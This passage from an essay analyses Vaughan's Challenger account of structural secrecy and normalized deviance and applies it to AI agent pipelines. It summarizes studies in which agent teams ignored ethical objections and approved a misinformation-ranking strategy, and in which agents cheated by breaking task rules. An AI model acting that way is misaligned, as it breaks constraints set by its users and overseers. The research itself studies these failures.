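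Even a manager who received all the paperwork would have depended on the booster project to interpret it. Before each review, the project distributed its risk assessments, and people from outside the project challenged them aggressively. But they could challenge only what the project had presented, and they had no measurements or tests of their own. According to Vaughan, the project's engineers had already judged the warning signs to be weak, mixed or routine, and they passed this judgment up the hierarchy. In January 2003, after foam had hit Columbia's wing at launch, doubts about an analysis of the possible damage disappeared in much the same way when a manager condensed a formal presentation into a short verbal briefing.

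### Why the safety offices did not step in

Vaughan argues that NASA's internal safety offices could not independently check the project's conclusions. They depended for both money and authority on the organization they were checking, so they lacked the means to run tests that might contradict its engineers. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall and Kennedy both put safety staff under the people they were checking, and that most safety groups at Kennedy reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to fly. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

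The safety staff was also shrinking in some places. Once NASA had declared the shuttle operational, it apparently expected routine flights to need less checking, and Marshall's safety staff shrank as the number of flights grew. NASA also shifted more of the checking to contractors, which left its own staff smaller and less skilled. The Commission heard many hours of testimony before it realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

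The outside panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, had a different weakness. The Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint or the joint's problems in flight. Congress had established the panel after a fire in an Apollo spacecraft in January 1967. It had at most nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. It began reviewing the shuttle program in 1971 and looked into the shuttle's tires, brakes, landing gear and booster nozzles, among much else.

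According to Vaughan, the panel was independent but inspected too seldom, and it heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers considered it serious. Its independence was also limited, because its full-time staff were all NASA employees. A separate panel on crew safety had been closer to the daily work and had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA merged it into another group in 1981, the year the shuttle first flew.

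The Commission thought that a properly run safety program might have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but more staff would not have been enough. Raines, who proposed cutting Level II's information, was a safety director, and the mislabeled problem reports came from a quality office. Even a large safety staff would probably have approved the project's charts if they accepted its view of the joint. Letting them run their own tests might have helped more. Arnold Thompson's bench test of cold rubber in March 1985 was simple, and a safety office with its own budget could have run one like it without waiting for Thiokol to release the results.

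After the accident, the Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all other safety offices. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and was funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee.

### Conclusions without their evidence

James March and Herbert Simon had already named part of this process *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The person who receives it has no good way to check it, and may not be able to tell how doubtful the evidence was.

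Large organizations could not work without this, because headquarters cannot reread every test report. But NASA's procedure also required engineers to find every component an "acceptable risk" before a launch. Vaughan writes that in reaching this verdict they were "routinely converting technical uncertainty into certainty". For example, Marshall called the erosion "allowable", which left out how thin the calculated margin was and that the margin held only if the primary ring sealed.

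A simple calculation shows how easily a caveat can get lost. Suppose that engineers attach one to their analysis and that each of four levels keeps it with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Even if each of four levels passes on 80 percent of the caveats it receives, only about 41 percent reach the top. For 90 percent to reach the top, each level would have to pass on more than 97 percent.

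The multiplication assumes that the levels act independently and that each is as likely to keep one caveat as another. Neither assumption held at NASA, where managers and engineers had similar training and similar ideas about what belonged on a chart. A caveat that seemed trivial to people at one level would probably seem trivial to people at the next.

Suppose half of all caveats look alarming and half look routine, and each level passes on an alarming one with probability 0.95 and a routine one with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8. About half of all caveats now reach senior managers, more than before, but 81 percent of the alarming ones do and only 18 percent of the routine ones. The managers could reasonably feel well informed, because they would hear most of the warnings that everyone recognized as warnings, even though they would miss most of the dangers that people lower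 down had stopped worrying about.

A caveat's chances of reaching the top were not independent from one flight to the next either. Each readiness review concentrated on what had gone wrong on the previous flight, so once the boards had accepted a kind of damage, caveats about it had little chance of coming up again. If the chain had started afresh before every launch, a caveat with a 41 percent chance each time would have had a 93 percent chance of reaching the top at least once in five launches.

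### A loop between the two

Structural secrecy and the normalization of deviance therefore make each other worse. When engineers came to see erosion as normal, they gave it less space in their briefings, so the people above them had less reason to question it and approved the flight. Vaughan says that the project's view of the risk became NASA's official view as each level affirmed it.

The approval must also have reassured the engineers, since every board in a hierarchy of critical boards had agreed with their analysis. But the higher boards were judging the same analysis with less information, so their agreement added little evidence that it was right. The approval still counted as a precedent the next time a damaged O-ring came back.

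This loop helps explain how headquarters could be told in December 1985 that a flight with two eroded rings had no anomalies. The report was correct by the standard the boards had approved.

### Whether more communication would have helped

The Presidential Commission described the problem as a failure of communication. Vaughan objects that this label draws attention away from the organization's structure. A more basic problem is that, for most of the period, the people who would have sent the extra messages thought the joint was safe enough to fly. According to Vaughan, even Leon Ray at Marshall and Boisjoly at Thiokol, two of the joint's most persistent critics, considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night before the launch. Even if they had briefed headquarters in person before every flight, they would presumably have recommended flying.

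At the August 1985 briefing, engineers gave headquarters the full history of the O-ring erosion but did not warn about cold. They recommended continuing to fly, and NASA did.

Still, "acceptable" concealed a wide range of opinion. A senior manager who understood how worried Boisjoly was when he wrote his July 1985 memo might have sped up the redesign or asked for tests in the cold, even without grounding the shuttle. Moore could also have learned a good deal from a table of leak-check pressures and damage rates, whatever the engineers had concluded from it.

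The case for more communication is strongest on the last night, because by then the senders no longer believed the risk was acceptable. People at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected a cancellation. George Hardy had promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, so one engineer speaking up at the end of the call might have been enough to stop the launch.

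In the years before that, sending top managers more information would have had a drawback. Vaughan thinks there was already so much information about every part of the shuttle that it obscured many problems. Somebody had to choose which few doubts deserved the top managers' time, and at NASA that was mostly the project staff, who had spent years coming to accept the O-ring problems.

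## Tests of the account in experiments and other industries, 2003 to 2026

Challenger and Columbia are not independent tests of Vaughan's account, because the same agency lost both shuttles and Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the second accident. But if the account is right, people outside spaceflight should also treat a danger as smaller once they have survived it, which researchers can test in an experiment.

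### Credit for being lucky

A *near-miss* is an event that would have ended in failure if not for luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people judge near-misses and what they do afterwards. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success. Only a failure changed the ratings significantly.

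The next experiments tested whether near-misses also change people's own choices. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover day by day, using estimates of possible wheel damage. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with this information tended to choose a riskier option because the risk felt lower to them.

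The near-misses did little to justify this, because a short run of lucky escapes is weak evidence of safety, as the calculation for 24 shuttle flights showed. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer after the near-misses but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

That differs somewhat from what happened at NASA, where engineers changed the official analysis and wrote down a limit for "allowable" erosion. The participants also had no customer to please and no boss telling them to think like a manager, so the experiments can't test the objection that Vaughan underrates power. They do support one step in her cycle, where a safe return makes the next approval easier.

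The effect does not seem to depend on inexperience. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a 2011 set of studies on hurricanes and floods found that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses. More than one research team has found the effect. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, ran four studies on why near-misses can lead to risky choices. He attributes the choices to neglect of the base rate, meaning how often such situations end badly. People neglect it more when they think in concrete detail, because they then give more weight to the case in front of them.

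Some near-misses are less reassuring than others. A homeowner whose house survives a hurricane undamaged may decide that it can withstand hurricanes, while a neighbor who sees a tree land a yard from the bedroom may decide the opposite. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. But AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace health specialists, reports that these alarming near-misses only brought precautions back to about the level of people who had heard of no near-miss.

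Evidence from real evacuations also complicates the account. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran, which came soon afterwards. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect among people who had been through the Bertha scare and did not find one.

The blackened grease in the booster joints after the cold launch of January 1985 could be seen as a close call or as a sign that the backup worked. The experiments suggest that the second interpretation would have made the next flight easier to approve, even without any new calculations.

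### Getting people to notice near-misses

Drift is not simply human nature if leaders can reduce the bias. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers tested whether they can in three studies with MBA students and NASA staff, reported in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (2014). Participants examined near-misses more critically after messages that stressed accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk.

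A later study looked for the same pattern in NASA's records of anomalies on uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. ScienceBlog reports that people recognized more near-misses when leaders emphasized a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The study is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, because leaders may talk more about safety when missions are already going badly, but it draws on two decades of real missions.

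### Learning from rockets that failed

If people draw the wrong lesson from near-misses, organizations might learn less from their successes than from their failures. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn*, studied this using orbital launch industry records from 1957 to 2004. They estimated separately how each organization's past successes and failures affected later performance. They found that organizations learned more effectively from failures, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

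This fits Vaughan's account but tests it only indirectly. In such data, a flight with badly burned O-rings counts as a success if it reaches orbit and returns, the same as a flight with clean rings. The data therefore cannot show whether an organization learned little from success or learned to tolerate damage.

There is also a problem with the statistics. Studies of this kind often fit a model like this one:

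*chance of failure = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures)*

A negative *c* means that past failures made another failure less likely, which researchers interpret as learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's paper among those using such a model and shows that the model can indicate learning even in random data.

We can see why by grouping a series of launches by how many failures came before each one. Every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because the launch after a failure belongs to the next group. So within a group, the failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest, and *b* comes out positive even if successes have no effect. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the model can fit the data only if *c* is negative.

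In one simulation, each of 1,000 attempts had a 1 percent chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. The model estimated that each past failure cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, more than the full 1 percent. It wrongly indicated an effect in more than 99 percent of 1,000 such simulations. A better method, which compared each operation with the next few, found little sign that surgeons learned from failures in real liver transplants.

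The critics did not reanalyze the launch data, and they acknowledge that adding other variables to the model can reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai may still be right, but their result is not strong support for Vaughan until somebody repeats it with a method that shows no effect in random data.

### Thirty-three studies and no experiment

Researchers have applied Vaughan's concept to workplaces such as hospitals, oil rigs, railways and chemical plants. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases in 2021 and found 147 items, of which 33 met their criteria. They excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents, so the review might have provided independent support. It lists the type of evidence in each paper, and these types fall into the following groups.

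| Main type of evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual article | 13 |
| Case study or studies | 7 |
| Interviews, observation or focus groups | 5 |
| Analysis of incident reports or malpractice claims | 5 |
| Review of earlier literature | 3 |
| Controlled experiment | 0 |

None of the 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed could isolate a cause. The closest to a test was an evaluation of a program on hospital wards, based on observation and two focus groups. Sedlar and colleagues coded passages from the papers into seven themes, such as production pressure and a lack of negative consequences, and diagrammed a model of how the themes might interact. One person did the coding, and the team calls the model "preliminary and untested". The review did not measure how often deviance became normal or how much it raised the risk of an accident.

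Some of the observations are still useful. In one study, train drivers said they routinely ran under caution signals for the whole of some journeys. In another, experienced pilots described getting used to bad weather. In operating rooms, clinicians sometimes disconnected monitors before a patient was fully awake, to save time between operations.

But most of these examples concern people who bend or break a procedure, while NASA's engineers followed procedures and accepted damaged hardware. The review defines the concept mainly in terms of deviant practices, and much of its material therefore isn't evidence for the process Vaughan found at NASA. The theme closest to that process, people getting used to a risk, appeared in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries but only 3 of the 14 on healthcare. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the healthcare papers. Researchers who study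 hospitals may be using Vaughan's term for something closer to ordinary corner-cutting under time pressure.

The review's search terms were "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, so the papers it found were by people who already thought the idea applied. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about AI companies, therefore goes too far in treating the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector examined.

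### Cases chosen for their endings

Most case studies in this field start with a disaster and work backwards. For example, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report in their 2011 article *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that multiple near-misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. But the same pattern would appear if 1,000 companies had near-misses and only ten of them went on to have disasters. To find out whether tolerating near-misses is dangerous, researchers would need to compare companies that tolerated them with companies that did not, including those where nothing went wrong.

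Those companies are hard to study. Presidential commissions rarely investigate an organization that drifts for ten years without a disaster, and one that stops in time may record only a delay and a repair bill. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure.

That is also a reasonable defense of Vaughan's book. She set out to explain how one decision came about, and a detailed history of one case explains that better than a survey of hundreds. But such a history does not justify predicting that an organization with similar habits will have an accident.

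Some research avoids choosing cases by their outcomes. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* covers risk-taking by pilots in normal operations, including pilots whose employers told them to take off and see how bad the weather was. When nothing went wrong, the practice could become normal for the group. This suggests that investigators don't just imagine the drift after a crash, though the review can't show how many such groups later crash.

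Another problem is that, in hindsight, an investigator can call almost any accident a case of normalized deviance. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* notes that people seem to find early warning signals after every major accident. Any large organization has old memos that look ominous once something has gone wrong.

Barkett and colleagues use the term "normalization of deviance" broadly. They apply it to operators' informal workarounds at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979. They also apply it to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, because a flight-control program on the plane gained more authority during development. Boeing judged each change acceptable, but not because passengers had repeatedly survived a known fault. Competitive pressure and weak oversight may explain most of that case without Vaughan's cycle.

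Vaughan addressed the hindsight problem mainly by reading NASA's documents in the order people wrote them. Other users of her term could also apply the conditions in her definition. It requires a standard from before the trouble started, a recorded departure from that standard, and an official decision to accept the departure. Later decisions should then cite the earlier one while accepting something worse. The O-ring history meets all of these conditions. Many accidents probably don't, and researchers could check that without using the accident itself as evidence.

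### The faults that did stop the shuttle

A comparison within NASA avoids some of these problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency stopped launching, sometimes for months, to correct wiring faults and cracked metal balls in the supports of the shuttle's propellant lines. It did not stop launching for eroded O-rings or falling foam. NASA was under pressure to launch in every case, so pressure alone can't explain why it stopped for only some faults.

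The Board's explanation is that the wiring and the cracked balls had a clear connection to losing a mission, while O-rings and foam looked like minor nuisances. This supports Vaughan's view that drift depends on ambiguous signals, and counts against the idea that managers would accept any risk to keep the schedule.

Even with this comparison, Vaughan's labels for signals may still be circular. A fairer test would be to give engineers the original fault reports with the decisions removed and ask them to rate how clearly each fault threatened the shuttle. If their ratings did not predict which faults had stopped flights, the labels "strong" and "weak" would only describe what NASA decided.

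Halting flights for one fault could also make it harder to halt them for another. According to the Board, delays for the cracked balls and for cracked liners in the propellant lines had used up the slack before a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. By the time Columbia flew, another long halt would have put that deadline at risk.

In a 2013 paper that Sedlar and colleagues describe, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers tracked the anomalies reported on shuttle missions and found that the number fell in the years before each disaster. They thought people had probably stopped reporting familiar problems, not solved them. For many faults, the number may have fallen because the shuttle was improving. But physical measurements show that the O-ring problem had not been solved. After one flight came back with two eroded rings, headquarters heard of no anomalies.

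### Organizations that seem to resist drift

In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these *high-reliability organizations*. Luce (2019), in *The Opposite of Complacent*, describes how their work changed the study of man-made disasters. People in these organizations treat small errors as signs of larger trouble and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier, whereas at Thiokol four managers overruled the engineers who knew the seals best.

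If such habits last for decades under pressure, drift is avoidable. Vaughan remarked that the launch decision was unlikely to have been otherwise, and these organizations contradict that only if NASA could have adopted their habits. This is uncertain, partly because carrier crews land planes constantly and see their mistakes quickly, while the shuttle had flown only 24 times in almost five years. Researchers also picked these organizations largely for their good records, which is the same selection problem in reverse. In December 1985 the shuttle program had never lost a crew, so someone choosing by record alone might have picked it too.

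The shuttle's flight software group is a better comparison because it was part of the same program, and Feynman found no sign of slipping standards there. The group had one big advantage over the booster engineers, since running a program again is far cheaper than firing another rocket motor. Still, the group's record suggests that the politics and budgets Vaughan describes did not force every part of NASA to lower its standards.

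### What would count against the account

Vaughan's cycle predicts that an organization's written limits will loosen after it survives unexpected damage. Researchers could record such limits at many organizations now, before anyone knows which will have accidents, and follow them for several years. If the limits tightened after such events as often as they loosened, the cycle would be a poor general account, even if it described the O-ring case well.

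A laboratory experiment could easily test the role of small steps. One group of engineers could see the O-ring record flight by flight, deciding each time whether to launch, while another saw the whole record through October 1985 at once. Vaughan suggested that seeing all the damage together might have shaken people's confidence, so the second group should be more reluctant to launch. If both groups approved the next launch equally often, the gradual build-up would have mattered less than she thought.

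A similar experiment could test structural secrecy. Researchers could give some managers all 26 charts from the February 1985 booster briefing, give others only the two that reached headquarters, and ask both groups whether to fly. If the managers with 26 charts were just as willing to fly, the shortened briefing would not explain why headquarters was not alarmed. The House committee would presumably expect that result, because it doubted that more information would have changed senior officials' decisions.

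## What is lost between model calls in AI pipelines, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can test structural secrecy more directly in AI pipelines than Vaughan could at NASA. They can give the same model the same task many times and change only the information each call receives, whereas nobody can rerun NASA's reviews with all 26 charts instead of two. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025. Career concerns cannot explain information lost between model calls, so the cause must be either how the system divides and shortens the information or the model's own tendencies. Comparing a pipeline with a single agent that receives all the information helps to separate these two causes.

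### How a pipeline divides information

Many pipelines consist of *agents*, AI models with an assigned role and tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose a company asks a pipeline to write a billing program. A manager agent splits the job into parts and writes a short description of each. A coding agent gets one description, often without the company's original request, and sends back a report when it finishes. The manager works from the reports, and a reviewer agent checks whatever it receives.

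Even an agent working alone can lose information, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. On a long job, the software that runs the agent uses *compaction*, which means it has the model summarize the work so far, removes the history from the window and continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that this usually happens when the window is 90 to 95 percent full. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarization is the default method in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. One compaction instruction, printed in *RECAP* (2026), is to write "a handoff summary for another agent". This wording is accurate even if the same model continues, because in the next call it has no better access to the deleted history than a different model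 would.

Each of these steps resembles a channel through which NASA's structure hid the O-ring problem.

| Step in the pipeline | What the next call may not see | Counterpart at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| A manager splits the task | The other parts, and any condition the description omits | Specialists who changed the putty or the leak check without comparing the damage record |
| An agent reports a result | The evidence behind the conclusion | A briefing cut from 26 charts to two |
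| Compaction replaces the history | Whatever the summary leaves out | Reviews that started from what earlier reviews had accepted |
| A reviewer checks the work | Anything the author did not send | Boards and safety offices that relied on the project's own analysis |

*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be completely safe. A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so two different histories can produce the same summary, and the next call cannot distinguish them. Keeping the right details would require knowing what will matter later, and the model has to write the summary before anyone knows that. Repeated compaction makes this worse because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, each pass works on the output of the one before and can only discard more.

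AI pipelines differ from NASA in ways that make information both easier and harder to lose. An engineer at Marshall could remember an odd result from years earlier or call a friend in Utah, whereas a model call has only its input and whatever its tools can fetch. But a pipeline's full record is easy to copy, and a model can read hundreds of pages that no senior manager would have had time for.

### Facts that agents do not share

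In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, an early catalog of failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of multi-agent system runs and sorted what went wrong into 14 types. System design accounted for 44.2 percent of failures, problems between agents for 32.3 percent, and poor checking of results for 23.5 percent. In one example, an agent had the required login format but did not pass it to the agent it was working with. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that even an organization of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed, which is close to Vaughan's view of NASA.

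*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories as this catalog, puts withholding information at only 0.8 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for incorrect verification. The figure for withholding may well be too low, because a fact that nobody mentioned leaves little trace in a record, while a wrong answer is easy to see. The catalog also came from systems whose agents shared a workspace, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). Such agents presumably have less private information to withhold.

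*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) avoided the first problem by deciding in advance which agent would hold which fact. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know the same seven facts, which make the wrong destinations look better. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, such as that the river is just below the bridge or that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together the facts show that only one destination is safe, but the agents do not know that their information differs.

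Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. *Consilience* (2026) recounts that human groups also tend to repeat what several members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. But on three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to both people and models, the gap between groups and fully informed individuals was smaller for people. Human groups scored 38.5 percent, against 60.4 percent for individuals with all the facts. GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3 percent, against 73.3 percent for a single agent with all the facts.

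The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. When each agent had to disclose everything in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did worse without this requirement because they did not look for facts they had no reason to suspect were missing. Jesse Moore likewise had no reason to suspect that facts were missing in July 1985, when he heard that a stronger leak check would solve the erosion.

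Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, reached 67 percent accuracy, and newer models may do better. But larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

### Constraints that drop out of the task

A missing fact can lead a pipeline to the wrong answer, while a missing constraint can lead it to do something its users or developers would not allow. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client whose business problem resembled a real federal enforcement case. In the other two, a software team wrote programs to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients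 to treat for sepsis.

In the main results, which are for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because they refused more often and refusals got very high ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which system had written them, gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

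Shen and colleagues propose two main causes. The first is that a condition tends to disappear if the manager does not write it into the sub-task. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, just did those jobs.

In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system would minimize misinformation. A different agent had written the ranking code, which ranked articles higher if they were *more* likely to be misinformation. As a result, 88 percent of the team's top 50 recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. Both exceeded the task's limit of 5 percent.

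Although Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work, they also describe the coding agents as having access to a shared set of files, so either could presumably have opened the other's. If so, the case is more like Marshall's quality office, which had the data on O-ring damage and never put it together, than like a manager who never received a report.

The second cause is that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the ranking agent to approve it. The ranking agent had developed a more balanced method but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work.

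Structural secrecy explains failures caused by missing information better than those caused by agents accommodating one another. One agent's proposal for a bank recommended targeting neighborhoods with household incomes below $45,000. It also recommended keeping records for "regulatory defense" because some agents had raised ethical concerns. The agent evidently knew of these concerns but treated them as a legal risk, so a fuller handoff might not have changed its advice. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents trained to be helpful accommodate one another when they should refuse.

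These causes are inferred from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself. Shen and colleagues did vary the consultancy's structure across 90 sampled teams, including hierarchical and flat ones, and found little difference. This suggests that dividing the work matters more than who reports to whom.

The choice of model made a large difference. The table shows how far teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

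| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two settings. In the third, both improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's models showed little or no gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its teams barely functioned. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules, teams did worse than single agents in only some scenarios.

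The results for Opus 4.5 only partly fit Vaughan's warning about replacing managers without changing the structure, because replacing the model alone nearly closed the gap in two of three cases. The study included no newer model, so the gap may be smaller now, but the news task is a reason not to assume so.

### Facts that survive without their rules

Shen and colleagues could not say exactly where each constraint disappeared. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at the handoff itself in *Facts Without Rules*. They wrote 36 scenarios in which the record contains facts the next agent needs, private details it does not need, and rules such as "do not include in the final report". A model then summarized the record for the next agent, and another model judged how well the summary preserved each item. An item scored 1 if intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent.

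In open-ended summaries, the rules scored about 0.80 on average. A 25-word limit lowered that to about 0.57, while the facts needed for the task stayed above 0.97. Under that limit, the summaries omitted 25 to 39 percent of the rules entirely, depending on the model, but none of the needed facts. NASA's descriptions of erosion as "allowable" lost their conditions in much the same way.

GPT-5-mini revealed the private detail in all 48 trials when the handoff contained the detail without the rule governing it, but in only two of 48 when the rule was explicit. When the rule was a vague "use discretion", the model revealed the detail in 44 of 48 trials.

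Wang and colleagues found that a single agent with the whole record revealed the detail more often than an agent given a short handoff that stated the rule explicitly. With the full record and its rules, GPT-5-mini revealed the detail in 20 of 48 trials, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller open model, did so in 11. With the handoff, GPT-5-mini revealed it in two trials and DeepSeek-R1-32B in one, perhaps because the rule was harder to overlook.

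That advantage may shrink as models improve. When given the raw record, a stronger model leaked in only one of 48 trials. But a model that follows a rule well evidently does not always pass it on well. When the same model had to write a 25-word summary, its rules scored only 0.53.

The reason for the uneven loss is still unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat rules as background rather than content, so they relabeled the same rules as instructions instead of context. Scores changed by only about 0.07 in either direction.

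Compaction produces a similar pattern on long jobs. Salle and colleagues studied agents that had to recreate a program from its behavior under three rules, which forbade copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first compaction summary was missing about one of the three rules and the tenth was missing about two, even though the compaction instruction explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

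Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which people gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed lost 6 percent of the requests for features but about 36 percent of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. A likely reason is that an agent can reread its files to see what it is building, while an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines how a summary can also add a permission that nobody gave.

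The usual test scores would not reveal these losses. More frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so anyone who watched only the scores would conclude that compaction was harmless. Similarly, counting the shuttle's safe returns did not reveal the condition of its O-rings.

Salle and colleagues did not show that losing the rules caused agents to break them. In their runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules cannot explain how the cheating started. The researchers suggest that the cheating may have caused the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

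### Patterns that nobody has noticed yet

In all these experiments, somebody had stated the missing fact or rule at the start. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, a player has to set two dials to match the state of two lamps and then press two buttons in the right order. Agents with no information almost never reached the goal in one life, but agents given a 300-character statement of the rules usually did, so the rules could fit in a short note.

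Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost 19 to 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history. For four of the six models, the chain reached about the level the single agent had reached after four lives.

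Two further versions showed where the loss came from. In one, each agent still received only a short note, but the note's writer could read the full record of every earlier life. In the other, each new agent received the full record. These are the average marks for the model GPT-6.1 Sol in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| What the player has from earlier lives | Average marks |
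|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

The total loss is 2.59 marks (4.24 − 1.65). Writing each note from the full record recovers 1.82 of those marks (3.47 − 1.65), or 70 percent. Most of the remaining loss comes from compressing the record once, and changing the agent causes almost none. Writing notes from the full record recovered 82 percent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40 percent for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

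These percentages may be somewhat too high because Liu chose the worlds with the largest losses. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61 percent. The worlds are also artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

Better instructions barely helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the old note and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes helped much more. At 1,500 characters the chain scored 3.83, apparently because the notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. According to Liu, a rule that takes several lives to discover first appears as observations that no single writer understands. The writer leaves them out because they don't seem to matter, so the next agent cannot combine them with its own.

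This may be the closest parallel to the missed effect of cold on the O-rings, which became obvious only when investigators plotted every launch together. Hardly anyone had worked it out before then, so few could have passed a warning up the hierarchy.

### One caveat through four calls

An ordinary caveat can disappear between calls, as in this invented example. A company wants to delete an old server and asks a pipeline to make sure its backups work. The first call tests the backups, the second compacts the tester's history, the third writes a report for the manager, and the fourth reviews the plan.

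| Call | Text it passes on | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
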